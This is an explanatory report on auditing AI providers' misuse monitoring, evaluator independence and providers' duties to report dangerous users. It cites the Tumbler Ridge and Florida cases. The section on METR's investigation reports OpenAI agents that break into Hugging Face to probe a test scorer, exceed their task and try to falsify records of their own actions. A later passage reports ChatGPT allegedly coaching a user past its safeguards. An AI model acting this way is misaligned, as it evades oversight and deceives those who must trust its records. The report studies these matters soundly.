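The paper's very uncertain cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million a year for the levels above. Even the highest of these is small compared with the cost of running a leading AI company. Trade secrets and the shortage of proven methods look like bigger obstacles than money.

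An audit's findings can also be correct for the system tested but wrong for other versions, or for the same system after it changes. A provider runs many versions of its models, some for particular customers, and auditors may test the best protected one. The provider may also loosen a classifier's threshold after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and audits to lapse when those conditions change.

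### Sampling traffic to find missed misuse

Auditors who examine misuse monitoring have less use for a model's weights. They need samples of traffic, test accounts, records of bans and information about staffing.

Auditors can use a sample of flagged conversations to check how often the provider's flags are correct and what its staff did about them. To find misuse that the provider failed to flag, they also have to read unflagged conversations, where misuse is rare.

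Suppose a provider has 100 million unflagged conversations from the past month. Auditors pick 3,000 at random, read them all and find no misuse. If 0.1% of the unflagged conversations involved misuse, the chance of finding no misuse in the sample would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.1%. Statisticians call the general shortcut the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at roughly 3 ÷ *n* after *n* clean results.

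But the provider may still have missed 100,000 cases in a month (0.1% of 100 million), even though the auditors found nothing wrong.

To bring the limit down to 100 cases, they would have to read about 3 million conversations and find no misuse. At two minutes each, reading them would take 100,000 hours, or about 60 years of one person's work.

A real audit had the same problem. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work, to find out how often it failed to offer crisis resources to someone at risk of suicide or self-harm. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations. Six involved such a risk, and Ash responded properly each time. By the rule of three, the failure rate was below 0.5% with 95% confidence, so there could still have been up to 100 failures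 in the 20,000 conversations.

A targeted search found more. A language model screened all 20,000 conversations, and clinicians read those it flagged but the company's own safety classifier had not. They confirmed 80 cases that the classifier had missed. Ash had still offered crisis resources in 77 of them, which left three real failures. A random sample of 600 conversations would usually contain none of the three. Fraudsters would be harder to find by either method because they have more reason than people in distress to disguise what they write.

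Auditors can combine random and targeted searches. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this every day. Its software is more likely to select posts that look risky or that many people have seen. To correct for this, it gives a post less weight in the estimate the more likely the post was to be selected. Every post has some chance of selection, so the estimate covers all of them.

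How much this would help at an AI provider depends on how well the risk score identifies misuse. If auditors sample 3,000 conversations from the riskiest million and find no misuse, they can estimate that the group contains at most about 1,000 missed cases. They learn nothing about the other 99 million conversations, where well-disguised fraud is likely to be.

Pinterest also has a language model do most of the reading, which cut the cost more than tenfold. With rare misuse, however, small labelling errors have large effects. Say the true rate is 0.1%, and the labelling model catches 90% of misuse but wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent conversations. It will label about 0.19% of all conversations as misuse, nearly twice the true figure. Auditors who know both error rates can correct the result:

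true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

= (0.19% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%) ≈ 0.1%

To learn the error rates, auditors have to check some of the labels themselves, and they can only count misuse they recognise. Invoice fraud is hard to recognise because a fraudulent letter looks like an honest supplier's letter. Even if 50 of the 3,000 conversations contained fraudulent letters, the auditors might pass every one.

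*Doing Audits Right?* (2025), a paper on audits of online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, recommends choosing the sampling method to suit each risk. For invoice fraud, auditors would do better to sample whole accounts and read several weeks of each, looking for a subscriber who writes as six different suppliers. In the letter-writing app, auditors would need the app company to separate requests by subscriber. Under zero data retention, the provider has no past conversations to sample.

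### Test accounts, ban records and staff

Auditors can use test accounts to measure a provider's detection rate, which can't be calculated from the provider's own misuse reports. Suppose auditors open 100 accounts and use each one as a certain type of fraudster would, and the provider catches 75. Its detection rate for that type of fraud is probably between 66% and 82%. If it had also banned 300 real accounts for the same fraud, there would be around 400 such accounts in total, about 100 of them undetected. This method works only if the auditors behave like real fraudsters, who change their methods when they get banned.

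Brundage and colleagues recommend secure environments in which auditors can simulate realistic traffic without the company watching or influencing the test. These work for testing classifiers, but to test the human reviewers as well, auditors need accounts on the live service. A few people at the provider would have to approve these accounts and keep them secret from their colleagues. Some of the accounts should go through downstream customers such as the letter-writing app, because the provider has the most trouble telling users apart there. The auditors would also have to invent the supplier and its clients so that nobody loses money.

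Ban records show what the provider did about the misuse it noticed. Auditors need the cases in which staff closed an account and those in which staff saw a warning but left the account open, with the dates, the reasons and who made the decision. They could then compare how the provider treated different customers. If it typically closed small accounts within a day of a serious warning but left the largest open for three weeks, it would need to explain the difference.

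Staffing gives auditors a rough check on the other evidence. The detector described earlier produced about 10,000 flags a month, enough to keep 36 reviewers busy at half an hour per flag. A provider with that many flags and only six reviewers must be ignoring most of them or spending about five minutes on each. Auditors can find out which by interviewing staff. AAL-2 includes interviews with safety, security, policy and product staff because written policies may not describe how people actually make decisions.

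A provider has legitimate reasons to restrict all of this access. Its logs contain customers' secrets, and an auditor who learned how its classifiers work could help an attacker get past them. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the company's premises, and point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. Auditors could also read sampled conversations on site and take away only the totals. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should count an unjustified refusal of access against the company, as financial auditors do.

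Access is also of little use without enough staff to use it. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries. They roughly estimate that a public body might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States. The AI Office's safety unit has just over 40. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies run the most sensitive grey- and white-box tests themselves, and leave much of the black-box testing and the review of company procedures to private auditors under public supervision.

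## How independent are the audits done so far?

An auditor with plenty of access may still write a lenient report if the company it examines selects it, pays it or edits what it publishes. The evaluation group METR has published several examinations of OpenAI and Anthropic and described the terms of each, so outsiders can judge how much freedom it had. The companies agreed to all of them voluntarily. The examinations covered the behaviour and dangers of AI models, and none tested how well a provider polices its customers. An auditor of misuse monitoring would have to settle the same terms with the provider, including which questions to ask, which records to open and what to publish.

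### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two worked for METR. The third came from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and was on a contract with METR. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

The two sides agreed on seven questions:

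- Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason about it?
- Did they try to hide their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the cybersecurity test they were taking contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question to be included. The agreement left out three subjects that METR had earlier said such an investigation could cover: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's plans to put things right. OpenAI also chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, although its agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and compromised more of the company's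 systems after 13 July.

These limits probably kept more useful information from readers than the redactions did. The report explains in detail how the agents behaved, but it does not assess whether OpenAI should have been able to stop them, which a regulator would want to know.

Within those limits, OpenAI gave the researchers more access as the work went on. It had planned for them to spend two days on its premises, but invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They started with about 285 records of what agents had done and thought, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack, and ended with about 1,300. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either.

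But they could test whether the company had given them everything. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked in their records for the agent that had written each one. From the matches, they estimated that their records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. An auditor of misuse monitoring could similarly pick random flags from a provider's detection software and look for the matching review notes.

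METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. The records were far too long for the three researchers to read, so they had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, where it ran about 5% of the agents. The researchers noticed that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. A competitor's model would have been more independent, but using one would have required OpenAI to send its records to the competitor.

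METR concluded that the agents in the attack mainly wanted to find out how a test's automatic scorer worked, although press reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, which encouraged them to look for ways to cheat. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. They also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small successful trials.

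OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The researchers could describe the terms of their work and say whether OpenAI had made any important cuts that the text didn't acknowledge. They reported that it had made none. But OpenAI let them publish only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while their private report to the company had more than 100.

The investigators also disclosed a worry that their investigation might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This affected their judgement calls while drafting and negotiating over cuts, though they stood by their conclusions. A company can evidently influence an evaluator that hopes to be invited back even if it deletes nothing, and a list of redactions wouldn't show that influence.

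### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports on how dangerous it believes its models are. In the August 2026 report, it claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) had been low in July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

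The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic included in the internal version but withheld from the public one suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

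A finding of low risk that depends on limited capabilities goes out of date quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 less than three weeks after METR published the review, and the review did not cover them.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could not compare its claims with the underlying records. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto their review. It did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions, making only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. The review's critical tone is good evidence that the possibility of a veto did not stop them from voicing criticism this time. But when companies can veto reviews, the published ones are less informative as a group, because readers cannot know whether a company has blocked others.

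METR had already criticised Anthropic in May, when it reported that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating research (METR, 2026). METR then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, so Anthropic apparently took the criticism seriously.

METR's access grew considerably in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team's six members have company hardware, office space and nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

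METR published two further documents on 5 November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

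| Examination | What METR used | The company's power over the text | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident, August | About 1,300 agent records, the agents' messages, conversations with staff | Redact non-public information | Some details, with the important cuts noted in the text |
| Misalignment risk, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Redact or veto | Nothing |
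| Risks from automated research, November | A private version of the risk report and extensive other internal data | Redact non-public information | METR describes all the cuts that mattered to its conclusions |
| Speed of research at Anthropic, November | Extensive internal data | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

More access gave METR better grounds for its conclusions, but it also meant METR had seen more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret. In the last case, readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

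### The dispute over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026) adds that, according to these people, both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

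OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes secret details and lets reviewers say when it has made large cuts. This fits the terms of the Hugging Face investigation.

Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, while it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms until they learn how its models work. But Anthropic held a veto over the review that METR published a week after this reply, even though METR had already reviewed its reports several times. METR and Anthropic had agreed those terms before the October announcement, and Jurkovic and colleagues expected different ones in future. Approval rights over new firms' reports are also a concern, because a new firm has the least reputation to support it if it wants to object.

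The companies' main argument is that evaluators who work inside a company see how it trains its models and could take those trade secrets to a competitor. Anthropic adds that some of the information would help malicious actors. It said its November redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. Withholding that information serves Anthropic's commercial interests, but there is also a safety argument for it if faster competition would make AI more dangerous.

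According to Reuters, the measures under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators at work, and stopping evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both would reduce leaks. But if a colleague were watching, staff might be less willing to tell an auditor about a valuable account that managers had left open. An auditor confined to one company would also find it harder to compare providers, and would depend more on that company's goodwill. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that secrets and evidence about risk can overlap, which leads to arguments and redactions.

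Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions, because researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Readers given only a verdict would have to trust the evaluator's judgement on questions that experts still dispute. Cotra was one of the Hugging Face investigators but wrote in a personal capacity. She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable and that her own team did not publish everything about its methods.

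Cotra expects publication to help in other ways. Companies could copy each other's safety practices, which they find hard to discuss privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from rapid progress, could help set standards. Readers could also tell a rigorous evaluator from one that a company hired for being friendly.

Much of the raw evidence in an audit of misuse monitoring would be customers' conversations and details of classifiers, which an auditor should not publish. But the auditor could report how many test accounts the provider caught, how long it took to act on serious warnings and how many people reviewed them. These figures reveal little about how to build a model, so a provider that wanted to redact them would have a much weaker trade-secret argument than Anthropic had in November.

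### Who selects and pays the auditor

When a company selects and pays its auditor, the auditor has a financial reason to avoid findings that would lose it the client. Suppose an auditor charges a provider $1 million a year and expects four more years of work. It discovers that managers routinely ignore warnings about large accounts, and thinks there is a 50% chance the provider will replace it for reporting this. Reporting the problem would then reduce the auditor's expected revenue by $2 million.

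Expected cost of reporting honestly: 0.5 × $4 million = $2 million

Suppose someone else re-examines one audit in ten and would always find the omission. The penalty would have to exceed $20 million to outweigh the $2 million, because the auditor has only a 10% chance of paying it. If the provider could not choose its auditor, the auditor would lose nothing by being honest, and a far smaller penalty would be enough. The calculation leaves out professional pride and reputation, which also give many auditors reasons to be honest.

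Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. But its first embedded evaluator, named in September, was Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture. According to The Next Web, Anthropic pays the firm and acknowledged when it announced the arrangement that evaluation should not work this way.

METR refuses payment for independent assessments, which removes the most direct conflict of interest, but an AI company still decides which assessors to let in. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a British institute for testing. A company that can choose its examiners has some influence over the result, even if it never pays them or edits their reports.

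Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot do the job Amodei described when he compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from examining Anthropic. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

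METR has twice said publicly that an Anthropic risk report was inadequate, which counts against the idea that these ties have made it compliant. The argument about authority is stronger, because Anthropic can stop inviting METR after a critical report, while a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment that tested what happens when firms no longer choose and pay their auditors. The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to have a yearly pollution audit. Each plant hired a private auditor, who measured its pollution and sent the results to the state's Pollution Control Board.

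The researchers worked with the board for two years, on 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the usual system. The others had their audits under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent engineers made back-checks, returning to a random selection of plants soon after the audit to repeat the measurements.
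- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

Auditors under the usual system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in their emissions. According to the back-checks, 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were inventing acceptable numbers. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied.

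The plants also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reduction came mostly from the plants that polluted most, which were most at risk once the board received accurate reports. Because the new rules were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much random assignment would have achieved without central payment or back-checks.

### What carries over to AI

An AI auditor who depends on a client for future work faces the same temptation as a pollution auditor in Gujarat, but the size of the effect there does not carry over to AI. METR has been willing to criticise its hosts, unlike the average auditor in Gujarat, and nobody has measured how often AI auditors misreport.

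Back-checks would work for some parts of a misuse audit. An engineer in Gujarat could repeat a measurement that had a standard unit and a legal limit. Similarly, another team could reread a sample of the flagged conversations an auditor had judged, or open its own test accounts and compare detection rates. It would have to do this before the provider deleted its logs or changed its classifiers. But nobody could back-check a conclusion that the risk of catastrophe is "low", because no instrument measures that risk.

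Random assignment is harder to copy because AI has only a handful of leading providers and few groups equipped to examine them, while Gujarat had hundreds of plants and enough trained auditors to cover them. If only three auditors were qualified, a provider could stay on good terms with all of them. The provider would also have to admit an auditor it had not chosen and who might visit a competitor next, which is what worries companies about embedded staff.

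Gujarat's plants could not opt out of the audit, and the auditors reported to a regulator that could punish the plants. METR's examinations of OpenAI and Anthropic were by invitation and ended in a published report. More truthful reports might change a provider's behaviour through bad publicity, but the Gujarat experiment gives no evidence that they would without a regulator to act on them.

### Supervising the auditors

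Accreditation would require auditors to prove their competence and disclose their ties before they examine a provider. This would stop providers from hiring friendly consultants with no relevant expertise. But the board in Gujarat certified its auditors, and many of them still misreported. Strict rules on personal ties would also disqualify some of the people who understand advanced AI best, because many of them have worked or socialised with the companies' employees. Requiring auditors to disclose their ties, and to withdraw only in the most serious cases, would be more workable while the field is so small.

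A body that inspects auditors would check their work as well as their qualifications. Congress created such a body for American financial auditing, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and its auditor turned out to have approved misleading accounts. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and others at least once every three years. An equivalent for AI could confidentially examine the evidence behind an audit, including what the company had redacted. It could have told the public whether METR's November conclusions followed from the evidence Anthropic withheld, without revealing that evidence. It would need its own expert staff and a legal right to see the auditor's papers.

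Under pooled payment, providers would pay a levy into a common fund, and the fund would pay the auditors. New York will charge large developers for part of its new AI office's costs, so collecting the money looks manageable. A pool would help commercial firms such as Faculty more than it would help METR, which takes no fee. It would do little if providers could still choose their auditors, because an auditor that wanted a share of next year's pool would have to please the providers. Pooled payment therefore works best when an outside body assigns the auditors. If there are too few auditors to assign at random, that body could at least choose them itself and change them regularly.

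Auditors employed by the state would be closest to Amodei's bank supervisors. A provider could not dismiss them, and with the right legislation they could see its records without negotiating over each one. If the law also limited how soon they could join an AI company afterwards, they might be able to examine several providers without being suspected of looking for their next job. But governments pay less than AI companies, and the EU's safety unit is already short of staff. State auditors would also depend on the government instead of the company, which is a real concern in the United States because the White House has growing influence over CAISI.

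A public body could combine these remedies by assigning private auditors, paying them from a levy and having its own staff repeat a random sample of their tests. This would need fewer officials than a fully public audit service. In an audit of misuse monitoring, two or three officials could open a few dozen test accounts a year and compare their results with the auditor's. The auditor would not know which audits the officials planned to repeat, and would have to send the public body its full report before the provider redacted anything for publication.

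## Must a provider report a dangerous user to the authorities?

An auditor might find that a provider banned a violent user within a day but told nobody. The ban only keeps that person off one product, and opening another account takes a few minutes. Some providers therefore also make proactive referrals, telling the authorities about a user's conversations without waiting for a request. American law requires providers to report any child sexual abuse material they find, but mostly lets them decide whether to report a user who seems likely to shoot someone. Canada, where one such decision preceded eight deaths, is still debating a bill.

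### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account, and OpenAI closed it for breaking the company's rules but did not contact the police. Employees debated whether to alert them, according to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026). On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself.

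OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). The company had considered a referral but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for making one. That threshold depended on timing as well as danger, and the shooting came eight months after the ban, so a reviewer in June 2025 could have been right that no attack was imminent.

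The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT either. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who came back, but the company found her second account only after her name became public. It then gave the details to the police.

By the time of the letter, OpenAI had relaxed its criteria so that it could refer a user who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now report the account it had banned in June 2025. That is one case, judged with knowledge of its outcome, and it does not show how many other accounts OpenAI would report to the police under the new criteria, or how many of those users would be harmless.

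OpenAI also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated system. Ministers had pressed for such commitments. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that they were disappointed after an earlier meeting and that the justice minister threatened new legislation. Osman's (2026) *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* reports that in March the AI minister asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to tell the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

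### The lawsuits

Victims and their families are suing OpenAI for negligence in California, and on 21 September 2026 the government of British Columbia announced that it had filed its own negligence suit in federal court in San Francisco. The province says that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the RCMP and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court had tested this claim when the province filed it. O'Leary mentions human review in the letter but does not say who made the final decision or whether anyone disagreed.

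The province also alleges that one phone call could have prevented the shooting. This may be difficult to prove because it depends on what the police would have done in June 2025 with a report about a teenager's conversations.

In mid-September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of the families' claims. It argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are, and that they involve the province's policing, mental health treatment, firearms rules and schools. Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, answered that OpenAI had decided in the United States not to report.

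On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled on a narrower question, whether the public may read the shooter's conversations. OpenAI and Altman wanted them to stay sealed. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she found no compelling reason to keep all of them sealed, especially as the press had already published many of the exchanges. She ordered that they be released on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. The two sides have 14 days to meet about how to file those under seal.

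OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law and the RCMP's investigation, but neither the province nor the RCMP had asked for secrecy. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI was negligent.

The magazine Mother Jones, citing unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT had told Van Rootselaar how to get round its safeguards by presenting shootings as fiction, and had suggested improvements to an ammunition device she had 3D-printed. If her chat records confirm this, the plaintiffs can argue both that the company kept quiet and that its product helped her. The records may also show how much a reviewer could have learned from her first account before the ban.

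### An arrest in Florida

Anthropic made the opposite decision seven months after the shooting. On 26 September 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly told its chatbot Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring software flagged the messages, and its review team reported them to law enforcement, according to the arrest report described in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026). Deputies arrested her at home without incident.

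By 30 September she faced a felony charge of making a written threat of a mass shooting or terrorism. The court set her arraignment for 2 November. She later said she used AI like a "diary", according to the sheriff.

Her messages named a target and a weapon, so Anthropic may have had less to guess at than OpenAI did. But even after her arrest, nobody knows whether she would have attacked anyone.

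The charge also raises a problem because Florida's statute applies to threats sent or posted in a way that lets another person see them, and she wrote to a machine. Prosecutors could argue that she should have expected Anthropic's staff to read the messages, but then the company's monitoring would help turn a private entry into a criminal threat.

### The duty to protect

The best-known American case on warning potential victims arose after a patient at the University of California told his psychologist in 1969 that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain the patient, but they let him go, and nobody warned her. He killed her two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim,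 and that telling the police might not be enough.

California has since narrowed the duty to cases where a patient has told a therapist of a serious threat of physical violence against a "reasonably identifiable" victim (Civil Code section 43.92). The therapist can satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to inform both the victim and the police.

It is unsettled whether chatbot providers have a similar duty. American law does not normally require people to protect strangers from someone else's violence. *Tarasoff* made an exception because of the relationship between therapist and patient. People tell chatbots equally private things, and the provider may hold a full written record. But the provider has not accepted the user as a patient, has no professional duty of confidentiality, and usually relies on software to read the conversation first. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations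 with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) cites legal scholar Anat Lior's proposal for a narrow duty to protect or warn, which courts would apply to AI companies case by case.

Even a therapist might have owed no duty under section 43.92 in the Tumbler Ridge case if Van Rootselaar never identified a victim. To win on this ground, the plaintiffs may need a court to extend *Tarasoff* from therapists to software companies and to impose a broader duty than California imposes on therapists.

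### The emergency exception

A provider that wants to report a user must also check whether the law allows it. The Stored Communications Act, a federal law from 1986, generally forbids email and online storage companies to disclose what their users write. But if a company believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay, the Act allows but does not require it to give the government communications that relate to the emergency.

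Congress wrote the Act for messages between people and for businesses that rented storage and processing on someone else's computer. Unlike an email, a conversation with Claude has no human recipient. But Anthropic stores and processes the user's text, much as the computing services of 1986 did for their customers. Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She was deciding whether to seal documents, so another court could reach a different conclusion after fuller argument.

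If the Act applies, a provider generally needs an emergency before it can volunteer a conversation to the police, and a vague fear of harm months away would not qualify. OpenAI's threshold in June 2025 was close to this standard. The Act also defines a "governmental entity" as an American one, so it is unclear whether the emergency exception would cover a direct message to the RCMP. If the Act does not apply, users lose its protection, and a company that stayed silent cannot easily claim that the law prevented it from reporting.

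The European Union goes further in Article 18 of its Digital Services Act, which requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, including one that is likely to happen. But a hosting service is one that stores information at its users' request, and it is uncertain how far a private exchange with a chatbot fits that description.

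### Canada's bill

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026. The bill would apply to AI chatbots as well as social media, and services would have to identify risks of harm and adopt measures against some of them (Government of Canada, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, 2026). A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the rules.

Bill C-34 does not appear to require a provider to report a dangerous user. According to *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, a critical article in the Epoch Times, section 58(1) would make chatbot services disclose any criteria they have for passing conversations to the police. A company with none could presumably say so. The commission could also publish guidance on when services should contact law enforcement, as GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* explains.

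Critics fear that large fines would make guidance binding in practice. The Epoch Times article argues that unclear duties, with penalties based on worldwide revenue, would encourage companies to monitor and report too much. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association expects platforms to suppress lawful but controversial posts to avoid fines, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*.

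*B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that British Columbia welcomed the bill but thought it fell short of what the province wanted. The bill leaves many details to later regulations. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) expects the government to find that choice hard to defend. In September, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn. In *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, Karadeglija (2026) could not establish whether Carney meant this bill or another.

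On 5 December, the bill was still before a House of Commons committee. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), the minister responsible, Marc Miller, had cited Tumbler Ridge in the bill's defence a week earlier and is open to changes.

### What companies tell their users

Companies currently set their own rules for referring users to the authorities, and users can learn those rules only from what the companies publish. Cheon and colleagues examined 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI in October 2026. They started from the principle that a company should use a conversation only to answer the user, so any other use needs a justification. They drew up eight criteria for a justified referral, based largely on American rules for doctors, therapists and communications companies.

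Each criterion is required, presumptive or recommended. A referral that fails a required criterion is unjustified. One that fails a presumptive criterion is justified only under a narrow exception that the company has announced in advance. Meeting a recommended criterion gives users extra protection.

| Criterion | Strength | What the six companies disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | Only OpenAI limited referrals to such harm |
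| Harm is imminent | Presumptive | Only OpenAI made this a condition |
| Identifiable person, place or group at risk | Presumptive | No company made this a condition |
| A person decides, on facts in the conversation, using factors published in advance | Required | Only OpenAI said that people decide; no company listed the decisive facts |
| Police receive only cases of risk to others, not self-harm | Recommended | Only OpenAI said this, in August 2025 |
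| The company sends only the necessary information | Required | Microsoft came closest, promising "limited information" |
| The state separately controls use of the conversation to punish the user | Recommended | Outside the comparison, because this is a job for the state |
| Advance notice of the procedure, and notice to the user afterwards | Required; recommended | Only OpenAI described both its procedure and its criteria; no company promised notice afterwards |

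OpenAI does well here only if its safety notice of April 2026 overrides its privacy policy. The notice limits referrals to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. The privacy policy, updated in September, allows the company to share data with governments for broader reasons, including to protect its own property. Neither OpenAI nor any other company explained which of its documents prevails. If the broader policies prevail, no company has limited its referrals to threats against life or physical safety.

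Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure when "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property. The Florida referral fits this policy, but many other referrals would too.

Cheon and colleagues studied only published rules, and a company with a vague policy may still make careful decisions. The three evaluators also wrote the paper and followed the same guidelines, so their agreement on 41 of 48 judgements is better evidence that they were consistent than that they were correct. The gaps in the documents are easier to verify. No company disclosed which specific facts lead to a referral or what exceptions it makes, and none said it tells users afterwards.

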